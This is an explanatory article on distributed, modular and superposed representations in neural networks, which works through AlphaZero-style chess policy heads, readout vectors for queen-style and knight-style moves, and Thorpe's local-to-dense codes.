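# Distributed and modular representations in neural networks, with queen-style and knight-style chess moves as the example

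## Activations, directions and the two families of chess moves

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers that later layers use. Anything the network has extracted from its input, such as which piece stands on a square or whether a king is in check, must be encoded in these numbers, and the form it takes there is called a representation. People often confuse two terms for describing representations. "Distributed" refers to how information is spread over the network's units, and "modular" refers to whether someone can read, change or remove one part without disturbing the others.

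Chess is convenient for studying both because it has few things to represent and their geometry is exact. Its moves fall into two families, the straight-line moves of rooks, bishops and queens and the L-shaped jumps of knights. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that taught itself chess, shogi and Go by self-play. AlphaZero's designers chose these two families, and its output layer scores each type of move within them using separate weights learned in training.

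### From activations to move probabilities

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. Each number belongs to one unit, or neuron. A chess network often computes one such list for each square. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) points out that when a network's layers feed strictly forward, the vector at a single layer determines everything after it, so researchers usually study one layer at a time.

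To get a score out of an activation vector $h$, the network takes a second vector $w$ of the same length, multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products:

$$h \cdot w = h_1w_1 + h_2w_2 + \dots + h_dw_d$$

This is the dot product. It is large and positive when the two vectors point the same way, zero when they stand at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing ways. If $w$ consists of learned weights that produce one output score, it is a readout vector, and the score is a logit. Logits can be any numbers at all. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising $e$ (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

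$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In an invented example, a network has three units and three candidate moves. Its activation vector starts as (3, 1, 2), and adding (1, 1, −1) changes it to (4, 2, 1).

| Move | Readout vector | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three squares north | (1, 0, 1) | 5 | 0.867 | 5 | 0.611 |
| Two north, one east | (0, 2, 0.5) | 3 | 0.117 | 4.5 | 0.371 |
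| One square west | (1, −1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.016 | 1.5 | 0.018 |

Adding (1, 1, −1) changed all three units but not the logit for "three squares north", because the added vector is at right angles to that move's readout vector. That move's probability still fell. Softmax makes the probabilities of all moves sum to 1, so a rise in one logit lowers the probability of every move whose logit is unchanged.

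A direction in activation space is a fixed vector, such as (1, 1, −1). A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, and how far an activation vector extends along a direction can represent how strongly a feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the colour red and a left-facing curve as examples for an image network. In a chess network, a feature might be "a knight stands here". Elhage and colleagues add that it would be very convenient if every neuron corresponded to one feature. Some neurons do seem to, but many respond to no single thing that a person can name, which is why researchers talk about directions. A neuron is the special case of a direction with a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else.

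The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. It is still unclear how far this is true. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one older type of network stores a word's position in nested shells. The weak version has many supporting cases but is almost impossible to refute, so Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature.

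How a property is defined affects how accurately a probe can predict it. In an experiment described in the survey, Nanda and colleagues took a network trained on records of Othello games and fitted linear probes, small models that predict a property from activations using dot products. Probes that classified the discs as black or white were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. The network was the same in both cases, and it had stored the discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than by colour.

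### Two kinds of network that can read a chessboard

A convolutional network treats the board as a stack of 8×8 grids, much as a digital photograph is stored as layers of red, green and blue. AlphaZero's input has one grid for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 on each square that holds such a piece and a 0 elsewhere. Including the grids for the seven preceding positions and for information such as castling rights, there are 119 in total. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the board. A filter computes a dot product between its weights and the numbers in one neighbourhood. It uses the same weights on every square, so a pattern learned in one part of the board can be detected in any other. With 3×3 filters, information travels one square per layer, so information about a bishop on a1 needs seven layers to reach h8. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this design suits Go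 better than chess, because a queen can cross the board in one move and a pawn can take a double step only from its starting rank.

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and can be the 64 squares in chess. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in terms of a residual stream, a running vector for each token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and all the layers' contributions so far. The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. Each head takes dot products between vectors derived from pairs of tokens and puts them through a softmax,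 and the resulting weights determine how much it copies from each token to each other one. The other type of layer processes each token separately. After the last layer, readout vectors turn the stream into logits. An attention head can move information across any distance in one step, for example from a1 to h8. Two heads can easily write to parts of the stream that do not overlap, because a head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large language model may have tens of thousands.

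### The two families of moves

We can describe a move by how many squares it goes east, $a$, and how many north, $b$, with negative numbers for west and south. A queen-style move has $a = 0$, or $b = 0$, or $a$ and $b$ equal in size. It goes one to seven squares in one of the eight compass directions, which makes 8 × 7 = 56 types. A knight-style move has one coordinate of size 1 and the other of size 2, which makes 8 types. No move belongs to both families, since 1 and 2 are neither zero nor equal.

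The names refer to the shape of the move, whichever piece makes it. A rook that goes three squares north makes the same queen-style move as a queen going three squares north. Bishops make diagonal queen-style moves. A king's moves are also queen-style, since it moves one square in any direction, or two sideways when it castles. Pawn moves are queen-style too, because pawns step one or two squares forward and capture one square diagonally. However, AlphaZero has a few extra outputs for a pawn that promotes to something other than a queen.

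Queen-style and knight-style moves do not overlap, and together they cover every square within two steps of a piece in any direction. A piece on e4 has 24 such squares, of which queen lines cover 16 and knight jumps reach the other 8. Some squares farther away are out of reach of both. Of the 4,032 ways to pick a starting square and a different destination, 1,456 are queen-style, 336 are knight-style, and the other 2,240 are moves that no piece can make.

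The moves in each family can also be broken into parts. A queen-style move combines a compass direction with a distance. A knight's jump combines three two-way choices: north or south, east or west, and whether the longer leg runs up and down the board or across it. A network could use these parts or treat each move as a single unit.

### Distributed and modular

The eight jumps are enough to show that a representation can be distributed without being modular, and the other way round.

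Suppose a network has eight units, one for each knight jump, and represents a jump by switching on its unit. This code is modular and not distributed. Cutting the connections from one unit removes its jump and leaves the other seven intact.

If the network has only three units, each on or off, they can form eight patterns, one for each of the eight jumps. If the patterns are assigned at random, 011 might mean "two north, one east" and 010 might mean "one south, two west". This code is distributed because each unit is on for half the jumps and each jump is represented by all three units together. It is not modular, because no unit means anything by itself. Switching off the last unit, for example, turns the first jump into the second, which differs in both direction and distance along each axis.

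The same three units can encode the knight's jumps by a rule instead of at random. One unit encodes north or south, one encodes east or west, and one encodes which of those two directions has the longer leg. Each jump is still a pattern over all three units, so the representation remains distributed, but the code is now modular because flipping the first unit mirrors the jump between north and south and changes nothing else.

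It is even possible to spread the individual properties over the units without losing that independence. Let $n$ be 1 for north and −1 for south, let $e$ be 1 for east and −1 for west, and store both in two units as

$$h = n\,(1, 1) + e\,(1, -1)$$

A dot product with (1, 1) gives $2n$, whatever $e$ is, and a dot product with (1, −1) gives $2e$, whatever $n$ is. Removing either unit would damage both properties, but moving the activations along either direction changes only one. The network is therefore modular in its directions but not in its units. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this a trivial sense of "distributed" because the code is only a rotated copy of one with a unit per property. The geometry is indeed the same, but an experimenter who removes units one at a time could wrongly conclude that nothing in the network is separable.

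A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. If a network stores more than $d$ features, their directions must overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

In a related sense, "module" can describe part of the computation. An attention head is a module if it does one job and an experimenter can remove it with limited effect on the rest. Such a head may still write a pattern over hundreds of units into the residual stream.

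### Where the ideas come from

The distinction between local and distributed codes became standard through connectionism, the movement in cognitive science that modelled thought with networks of simple, neuron-like units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast a local scheme, which has one unit per entity, with a distributed scheme, in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. They value the distributed scheme mainly because it uses the units' processing abilities efficiently, but also for other advantages, including automatic generalisation. If a network stores chimpanzees and gorillas as similar patterns, training it to associate chimpanzees with liking onions changes connections that the gorilla pattern also uses, so the network comes to associate gorillas with liking onions too. With one unit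 per animal, this generalisation requires an extra mechanism. *Distributed Representations* treats distributed codes as compatible with modules and proposes distributed patterns inside separate modules, a design it describes as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

Directions became prominent with word vectors, lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words near it in text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov et al., 2013) gives the classic example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". This strongly suggests that the same gender direction links "man" to "woman" and "king" to "queen".

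The result is weaker than its reputation suggests. The usual software excludes the three input words from the possible answers. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed that restriction, accuracy on the standard test fell from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the arithmetic returned the word it had started from, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The step along the direction often seems too short to reach a different word. The vectors still have some structure, and Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer an explanation for it. They assume that a word is a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. The ratio of how often two words appear together to how often they would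 by chance is then a product with one factor per attribute. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so vectors that reproduce the logarithms are also sums, with one direction per attribute, and the king and queen arithmetic is exact in the idealised, noise-free model. In tests on Wikipedia text, vectors built from the logarithms did better at analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios.

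## How a chess network gives each type of move its own vector

AlphaZero scores possible moves in its policy head, the last part of the network. The final layer contains one vector of learned weights for each type of move, so anyone who has the network's weights can read off the vector for "two north, one east". Researchers can therefore skip part of the search they would need to find, for example, a gender direction in word vectors.

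### Sixty-four squares and 73 types of move

Silver and colleagues describe a chess move by the piece's starting square and where the piece goes from there. The policy head outputs a stack of 73 planes, each an 8×8 grid of scores. The plane gives the type of move, and the position within the plane gives the starting square.

| Planes | What they cover | Scores | Scores that could belong to a legal move |
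|---|---|---|---|
| 56 queen-style | 8 directions × 7 distances | 3,584 | 1,456 |
| 8 knight-style | 8 jumps | 512 | 336 |
| 9 underpromotions | 3 pieces × 3 pawn moves | 576 | 66 |
| 73 in all | | 4,672 | 1,858 |

An underpromotion turns a pawn into a knight, bishop or rook. The three pawn moves are a step straight ahead onto the last rank and a capture to either side (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*). A pawn that becomes a queen uses the ordinary plane for one square north, northeast or northwest. About 60 per cent of the 4,672 scores can never correspond to a legal move, because the move would take a piece off the board or promote a pawn that is not on the seventh rank.

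A bishop's move from f1 to b5 is the entry for f1 in the plane "four northwest", and a knight's move from g1 to f3 is the entry for g1 in the plane "two north, one west". The output does not specify the piece, because the origin square already determines it.

### From activations to scores

After each block of layers, AlphaZero's network has 256 numbers for each square, or 16,384 for the whole board, according to McGrath and colleagues. The 2018 version of the AlphaZero paper, in *Science*, describes how the network gets from there to the scores, in a passage that Shawul (2019) quotes in *A0 policy head ambiguity*, a thread on a chess programming forum. The body of the network has one convolutional layer and 19 residual blocks, each of which applies two more convolutional layers and adds their result to its own input. The policy head then applies another convolutional layer, replaces negative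 numbers in the result with zero (rectification), and applies a final convolution with 73 filters. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a later analysis of AlphaZero, also describes a policy head with two layers.

Suppose that each of the 73 filters covers a single square at a time, which makes the last layer a 1×1 convolution. Let $h_s$ be the activation vector that the head's first layer computes for square $s$, with 256 entries like those in the body. The logit for move type $k$ from square $s$ is then

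$$z_{s,k} = w_k \cdot h_s + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the readout vector for that type of move, and the bias $b_k$ is a single learned number that raises or lowers the type's score on every square. Neither depends on the square, so the network uses the same vector for "two north, one east" on b1 as on f5, and the scores differ only because the activations differ.

The *Science* paper does not say whether the last filters in the policy head are 1×1. It gives only their number, although it gives sizes for the filters in the body (3×3) and for a layer in the value head (1×1), the part that predicts the result of the game. Shawul reads the missing size as 1×1. Wider filters can produce the same kind of output, as 3×3 filters do in CrazyAra, the program described in *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (Czech, Willig and colleagues, 2019). With 3×3 filters, the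 formula has the same form, but $h_s$ becomes the stacked activations of the square and its eight neighbours, with zeros for neighbours beyond the edge of the board. Each type of move still has one readout vector, but with 256 channels that vector and $h_s$ each grow to 9 × 256 = 2,304 entries.

With 1×1 filters, the score of a move depends only on the numbers stored at the square where the move starts. If a queen on d1 can capture a rook on d8, the earlier layers have to carry information about d8 to d1 before the policy head can use it. The body has 39 convolutional layers, and seven are enough to carry information across the board.

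After the softmax, Silver and colleagues set the probability of each illegal move to zero and rescale the rest, which gives the same result as a softmax over the legal moves alone.

### Two readout vectors worked through

In an invented example with only two dimensions, a square has the activation vector $h = (2, 1)$. The readout vector for a queen-style move is $q = (1, 0)$, the one for a knight-style move is $n = (0.2, 1.4)$, and both biases are zero. The logits are

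$$q \cdot h = 2.0 \qquad n \cdot h = 0.2 \times 2 + 1.4 \times 1 = 1.8$$

If these were the only two moves, the knight-style move would have a probability of $1/(1 + e^{0.2})$, or 45 per cent. The table shows the effect of two changes to the activations.

| Change to $h$ | New $h$ | Queen-style logit | Knight-style logit | Probability of the knight-style move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 45% |
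| Add half of $n$ | (2.1, 1.7) | 2.1 | 2.8 | 67% |
| Add (0, 0.7) | (2, 1.7) | 2.0 | 2.78 | 69% |

Adding half of the knight-style vector raised the knight-style logit by 1, but it also raised the queen-style logit by 0.1. The two readout vectors are about 82 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.2, so any step along $n$ also changes the queen-style score slightly. To change only the knight-style score, an experimenter has to remove the part of $n$ that lies along $q$, which leaves (0, 1.4). The change in the last row is half of this vector.

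In a real position, at most one of the two families is legal from any one square, because the piece there either is a knight or is not. The rule against illegal moves removes the other family, so these two moves could not compete in this way. A knight-style move competes with queen-style moves from other squares, which have their own activation vectors. Suppose d1 holds a queen and has activations (2, 1), and g1 holds a knight and has activations (1, 1). The logits are 2.0 for the queen's move and 1.6 for the knight's. Adding half of $n$ to the activations on g1 raises the knight's logit to 2.6 and leaves the queen's at 2.0, whatever the angle between the readout vectors. Overlap among the eight knight-style vectors has more effect, because a knight's jumps compete with each other and their logits are all computed from the same $h_s$.

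The readout vectors also have to settle which piece moves. Write $\bar{w}$ for the average of all 73 readout vectors. The logit splits into two dot products and the bias:

$$z_{s,k} = \bar{w} \cdot h_s + (w_k - \bar{w}) \cdot h_s + b_k$$

The term $\bar{w} \cdot h_s$ is the same for every move from square $s$, so it raises or lowers all moves of the piece there relative to those of other pieces, without affecting where that piece goes. The choice between two moves of the same piece depends only on the difference between their readout vectors, plus the difference between their biases. A large component shared by all 73 vectors would therefore not be specific to any type of move, and the raw vectors for two jumps might be similar mainly because of it.

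### What the squares share

With 256 channels and 1×1 filters, the last layer has 73 × 256 = 18,688 weights, plus 73 biases. If every square had its own set of readout vectors, there would be 64 times as many weights, or 1,196,032. The amount of calculation would be the same, because the network computes a dot product for each of the 4,672 scores either way. Sharing the vectors across squares also gives each weight more training examples. Every jump of the type "two north, one east" in the training games helps adjust the same vector. Without sharing, the vector for that jump from a1 could be trained only on positions with a knight on a1.

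A vector shared across squares cannot treat them differently. A pawn's double step is legal only from its starting rank, and castling only from the king's starting square, so the activations must encode any such dependence on location. This is awkward for a convolutional network, which uses the same filters everywhere. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, has an input that is always 1 on every square. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer network design, describes this input as a relic meant to help convolutional networks detect the edge of the board.

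The simplest case of a shared readout vector comes from Go, where every move except passing places a stone. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes a policy head that applies a single 1×1 filter to all the channels to produce 361 scores, one for each point on the board. This is the formula above with just one $w$. The head leaves out passing, which has no location.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had a different kind of head. It reduced the 256 channels to two and then used a dense layer, in which every output has its own weight for every input, to produce 362 scores. Lc0 began with a similar design for chess. According to Shawul, it reduced the board to 32 channels and computed 1,858 scores from all 2,048 resulting numbers, which takes 3.8 million weights. The number of scores matches the total in the last column of the first table, so there was one score for each move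 that could ever be legal. Each score had its own readout vector over the whole board. The moves g1–f3 and b1–a3 are the same kind of jump, but their readout vectors shared no weights.

The choice between the two designs seems to matter little for playing strength. Silver and colleagues also tried a flat list of moves for chess and shogi, and report almost identical final results and slightly slower training, but give no figures. Shawul trained both kinds of head on two small networks. On the larger one, the head with planes chose the right move in 27.58 per cent of positions and the dense head in 27.55 per cent. On the smaller one, the dense head did better, with 24.87 per cent against 22.99. These are single runs scored on training data, so the gap on the smaller network may be noise. Lc0 had changed to two convolutional layers and the 4,672-score output by 2021, according to *Neural Networks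 for Chess* (2022).

The designs differ more in what the activations on a square can mean. Czech and colleagues saw this when they gave CrazyAra a head like AlphaGo Zero's. CrazyAra plays crazyhouse, a variant of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. With two channels, the dense layer had only 128 numbers from which to score 2,272 possible moves, so the network used squares that rarely mattered in play, usually on the queenside, to store information such as which type of piece to drop. When a game did use those squares, training became unstable, and Czech and colleagues needed at least eight channels to make it reasonably steady. A dense layer allows this kind of code because every output can depend on every square. With planes and 1×1 filters, the scores for moves that start on a square come only from the numbers on that square, so those numbers have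 to describe the moves.

### What the designers fixed and what training found

Silver and colleagues list the chess knowledge they built into AlphaZero. They arranged the outputs as planes to match the grid of the board, and used the rules for how pieces move to choose the planes. The 73 move types, the indexing by origin square, the sharing of weights across squares and the removal of illegal moves were in place before training began.

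Related programs divide moves into planes differently. AlphaZero uses 139 planes for shogi. Of these, 64 are for queen-style moves, because the board is larger than in chess, and two are for knight-style moves, because a shogi knight only jumps forwards. Another 66 cover the same moves with promotion, and the last seven cover dropped pieces. A shogi move that promotes therefore has a different readout vector from the same move without promotion, whereas in AlphaZero's chess network a pawn's promotion to a queen shares its vector with ordinary one-square moves. CrazyAra gives promotion to a queen three planes of its own.

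The meaning of "east" also depends on a design choice. AlphaZero always views the board from the side of the player to move, so "north" means forwards for both colours. McGrath and colleagues write that it flips the board both vertically and horizontally when Black is to move, which rotates it by 180 degrees. White then castles kingside by moving the king two squares east, and Black by moving it two squares west. CrazyAra's flip keeps the queen to the left of the king for both players, so kingside castling is "two east" for either colour. Kingside castling therefore has two readout vectors in AlphaZero and one in CrazyAra, a difference that was designed rather than learned.

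The weights started out random, and gradient descent adjusted them to bring the policy closer to the move probabilities from AlphaZero's search, which plays out many continuations before choosing a move. Each adjustment moves $w_k$ towards the activation vectors of squares from which the search gave that type of move a higher probability than the network did, and away from those where the search gave it a lower one. The earlier layers change at the same time, so the readout vectors and the activations develop together, and their coordinates have meaning only in relation to each other. If someone shuffled the 256 channels and reordered the entries of every readout vector to match, all the scores would stay the same, so comparing the vectors for the same jump in two networks entry by entry is pointless.

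This layer has eight knight-style vectors, one for each jump, and 56 queen-style ones, but no general "knight" vector. The designers' table groups the moves into families, but the last layer treats all 73 planes alike. It does not tie "two north, one east" to its mirror image, or "three north" to "four north". Training may still make related vectors similar, or build each queen-style vector from a part for direction and a part for distance, but that would be a finding about a particular network. An analyst could average the eight knight-style vectors and call the result a knight direction, but would then need to test whether it corresponds to anything the network uses. The 73 vectors could also all be at right angles to one another, since 256 dimensions leave enough room, but the training objective does not require this.

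These vectors also need careful interpretation because illegal moves may be excluded during training. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) exclude them in both training and play in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, an earlier paper on the design of Lc0's transformers. Under that rule, a knight-style readout vector in an AlphaZero-type head would only have to score jumps from squares where there is a knight. It would have to separate good jumps from bad ones but not detect knights, so it might contain no trace of the feature "a knight stands here".

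### Heads that score a move by its two squares

Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* notes that Lc0 later replaced its convolutional network with a transformer. Its policy head changed too. Monroe and Chalmers introduced a head that identifies a move by its origin and destination. Maia-3, the latest in a series of networks that predict human players' moves, uses the same design, which Monroe and colleagues call a source–destination head.

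The transformer ends with one activation vector $x_s$ for each square. From these, the head computes two further vectors for every square, a query for its role as an origin and a key for its role as a destination, by multiplying with two learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The logit for a move from $s$ to $t$ is the dot product of the two, scaled by the square root of their length $d$:

$$z_{s \to t} = \frac{(W_Q\,x_s) \cdot (W_K\,x_t)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

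Attention heads use the same calculation to compare tokens. Here it produces a 64 × 64 table of scores, one for every pair of squares. Promotions need an extra step, because a pawn that moves from e7 to e8 can become any of four pieces. The head computes a bias for each piece from the key of the destination square and adds it to the score of the move.

This formula has no equivalent of AlphaZero's readout vectors. The moves g1–f3 and b1–a3 are both "two north, one west", but the only learned weights they share are the two matrices, which every other move also uses. There is also less need to gather information in one place. The head reads the vectors for both ends of the move, so relevant information about f3 can stay in the vector for f3.

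A product of two vectors can still pick out a knight's jump if the vectors contain the right information about location. In an invented example, number the files and ranks from 1 to 8, so that g1 is (7, 1) and f3 is (6, 3). Let the key for a destination $(x, y)$ be $(x, y, x^2 + y^2)$. If the network favours the destination $(u, v)$ for the piece on some square, let the query for that square be $(2u, 2v, -1)$. Leaving out the scaling, the dot product is

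$$2ux + 2vy - x^2 - y^2 = u^2 + v^2 - \left[(x-u)^2 + (y-v)^2\right]$$

The score is largest at the favoured destination and falls with the squared distance from it. For a knight on g1 with f3 as its favoured destination, the query is (12, 6, −1), and the scores for the three possible jumps to f3, e2 and h3 are 45, 43 and 41.

In this code, a type of move does have its own vector. Adding (−2, 4, 0) to a query that favours the piece's own square, such as (14, 2, −1) for g1, makes it favour the square two north and one west, and the same addition works from any origin. This vector is not among the head's weights, so the earlier layers would have to learn to add it to the query. They would also have to learn the coordinates of every square. The example shows one way the head could represent jumps, but it is not evidence that Lc0 or Maia-3 represents them this way.

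The head's size does not restrict which moves it can favour. A table of dot products between 64 queries and 64 keys can contain any numbers if the vectors have at least 64 entries, and those in Lc0's large transformers have 1,024. Monroe and Chalmers tried giving the head explicit information about the relative positions of squares and saw no improvement. They suggest that this is because the vectors have far more entries than the board has squares. The body of the network does benefit from such information, which in *Chessformer* comes from attention biases that can reflect how pieces move.

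At a width of 256, the last step of the new head uses two square matrices with a total of 131,072 weights, about seven times the 18,688 in AlphaZero's final layer under the 1×1 reading. Monroe and colleagues write that the design makes the network easier to interpret without making it play worse. Their main comparison of playing strength found a gain of 105 to 112 Elo points, enough to score about 65 per cent against a previously equal opponent. But it compared a complete transformer with a complete convolutional network, so it does not isolate the head's contribution.

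Other networks for predicting human moves use different outputs. Monroe and colleagues describe Allie, which treats a game as a sequence of moves, as a language model treats text as a sequence of words, and chooses the next move from a vocabulary of 1,968. The table compares how these designs handle the same type of jump from two different squares.

| Output | Number of scores | What g1–f3 and b1–a3 have in common |
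|---|---|---|
| Planes (AlphaZero) | 4,672 | One readout vector for "two north, one west" |
| Flat list (early Lc0) | 1,858 | No readout weights |
| Vocabulary of moves (Allie) | 1,968 | No entry in the vocabulary |
| Source–destination (later Lc0, Maia-3) | 4,096, plus promotions | Two matrices that all moves use |

Only the first of these designs guarantees a vector for each type of move. In the other three, a researcher has to examine the activations to find out whether the network represents "two north, one west" as a single thing, as with gender in word vectors.

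## Local, compositional and superposed codes

A network whose output layer has no vector for "three squares north" can still store that move in its activations in several ways, and people call most of them "distributed". Olah argues that the word covers two different ideas. In composition, a network represents independent features, such as a direction and a distance, and combines them to describe a case. In superposition, it represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The two have different advantages and compete for the same space.

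*Local versus distributed* (2005), an earlier commentary on connectionist models in psychology, calls the terms a poor description of neural codes and suggests that a better taxonomy might settle some of the disputes. Olah starts from four codes that Thorpe proposed in 1989 for coloured shapes. Thorpe's labels run from "local" to "high-distributed", as if along a single scale, but Olah thinks the codes differ in two separate respects. Queen-style moves can replace the coloured shapes, with eight directions for the colours and seven distances for the shapes.

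### Four codes for 56 moves

In all four codes, each unit is either on or off. The mixed code in the table is one of several possible versions.

| Code | Units | Units on for each move | Change in "five north" when training raises "three north" by 1 | Moves affected if one unit fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 56 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compositional | 15 | 2 | 0.5 | 7 or 8 |
| Mixed | 10 | 4 | 0.5 or 0.75 | 16 to 28 |
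| Dense | 6 | 0 to 5 | Depends on the numbering | 24 to 28 |

The local code gives every move its own unit. Suppose a later neuron computes a weighted sum of the units and fires if the sum passes a threshold. With weights of 1 on some moves and 0 on the rest, it can select any set of moves. It could fire for "three north" and "two east" but not for "two north" or "three east". It could also fire for all seven north moves, so a probe can find "north" in a network that has no such feature. The layer can hold several moves at once by switching on several units. However, training the later neuron on "three north" does not change its response to "five north". If a unit fails, the network loses one move and keeps the other 55.

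The compositional code, which Thorpe calls semi-local, has one unit for each direction and one for each distance, or 8 + 7 = 15 units. A later neuron can select all north moves with a weight of 1 on the "north" unit and a threshold of 0.5. To select only "three north", it needs weights of 1 on the "north" and "three" units and a threshold of 1.5. The neuron cannot select the odd set from the previous paragraph, because the two moves it should accept together use the same four units as the two it should reject.

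In return, training on one northward move also affects northward moves of every other distance. As with AlphaZero's readout vectors, training shifts the later neuron's weights along the current activation vector. To raise the sum for "three north" by 1, it adds 0.5 to each of the weights from "north" and "three". The sum for "five north" then rises by 0.5 without any training on that move. If the north unit fails, the seven northward moves lose their direction but keep their distance. Failure of a distance unit removes only the distance from the eight moves that use it.

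Six units have $2^6 = 64$ patterns, enough for 56 moves, whereas five units have only 32. Numbering the moves from 0 to 55 in an arbitrary order and writing each number in binary gives a dense code, which Olah describes as maximal superposition. A later neuron can select any single move, with a weight of 1 on each unit that should be on and −1 on each that should be off. It usually cannot select all the north moves and no others, because their seven patterns have nothing in common. Training on "three north" also affects any move that shares its active units, whatever that move's direction. The layer cannot hold two moves at once, since switching on the units for both may produce the pattern of a third.

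A failed unit does the most harm in the dense code. If the last unit is stuck at "off", the pattern for number 27 becomes the pattern for number 26, so later neurons receive the same input for both. In the other three codes, the damaged patterns still differ from all the rest, so retraining the later neurons could repair the fault.

Thorpe's remaining code, which he calls semi-distributed, mixes the two strategies. It keeps colour and shape separate, but no colour or shape has a unit of its own. For example, units A and B together represent green, and units D and E together represent a square. A version for chess moves could use two groups of five units, one for direction and one for distance. Five units form ten pairs, which is enough to give each direction or distance its own pair.

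If north is AB, a neuron with weights of 1 on A and B has a sum of 2 for north and at most 1 for any other direction, so a threshold of 1.5 selects north at every distance. However, a single neuron cannot select every set of directions, whatever its weights and threshold. For example, if south is CD, east is AC and west is BD, it cannot accept north and south while rejecting east and west. Learning about north carries over to all distances, as in the compositional code, but half as much also carries over to east, which shares unit A. If the pairs are spread evenly across the units, a failed unit damages three or four directions, or two or three distances.

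Groups of three units would also work, because three units have eight patterns. A mixed code can therefore use as few units as the dense one, with three for direction and three for distance. The dense code is hard to use largely because its numbering is arbitrary. This arrangement would remove that problem, although a failed unit would still make some moves indistinguishable.

### Rotated codes

Rotated copies of a local code, which Olah counts as distributed only in a trivial sense, need graded activations, so they have no counterpart among on-off codes. A rotation $R$ leaves all lengths and angles unchanged:

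$$(Ru) \cdot (Rv) = u \cdot v$$

The rotation keeps the 56 moves at right angles to one another, so they still take up 56 dimensions.

Rotating the code changes what the individual units do. If the code is rotated so that every move uses all the units equally, and the readout vectors are rotated to match, a failed unit lowers each move's own score from 1 to 55/56 instead of lowering a single move's score to 0. Rotation also changes the effect of rectification, which acts on each unit separately.

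A definition of superposition therefore has to refer to directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a definition with two conditions. Every feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature, and a single decoder must be able to recover all the features to a chosen accuracy. A rotated local code fails the first condition, even if each neuron responds to many features.

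Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are weak evidence of superposition, because they can also arise by chance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found such neurons in networks with enough room to give every feature its own direction. The random starting weights had pushed several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity could keep them there.

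### Why composition and superposition compete

A layer of $m$ on-off units has $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can combine freely, they have $2^n$ combinations. Each combination needs its own pattern, so $n$ cannot be larger than $m$. If no two features ever occur together, the layer only has to distinguish $n + 1$ cases, including the case in which none is present, so it can store up to $2^m - 1$ features. For example, six units can store six features that combine freely or 63 that never occur together.

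Composition and superposition use the same limited supply of patterns. Olah points out that people often credit distributed representations with both generalising to new cases and storing more features than there are neurons. The first benefit comes from composition and the second from superposition, so a network that gains more of one tends to have less of the other.

Many features lie between these extremes. These features, which researchers call sparse, can occur together but are usually absent. The table gives the smallest number of on-off units that can distinguish every allowed combination of 56 features.

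| Most features present at once | Combinations | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 6 |
| 2 | 1,597 | 11 |
| 3 | 29,317 | 15 |
| 56 | $2^{56}$ | 56 |

When at most three features are present at a time, 15 units can represent what would otherwise take 56. Olah describes the combinations that rarely or never occur as holes in the space, which the network can use to store other features. If a combination is merely rare, the network can tolerate an occasional mistake.

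A code needs enough distinct patterns, and later layers must be able to decode them. Weighted sums of six numbers cannot produce 56 scores that all vary independently, so a densely packed code needs a non-linear step such as a threshold.

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a single unit stores two features. Its value is 1 if only the first feature is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. Rectifying the value recovers the first feature, and rectifying its negative recovers the second. If both features are present, they cancel out and both readouts are 0. When each feature is present independently with probability $p$, this failure occurs with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.05$, that is one input in 400, and the rectified readouts explain 95 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains only 50 per cent, however rare the features are.

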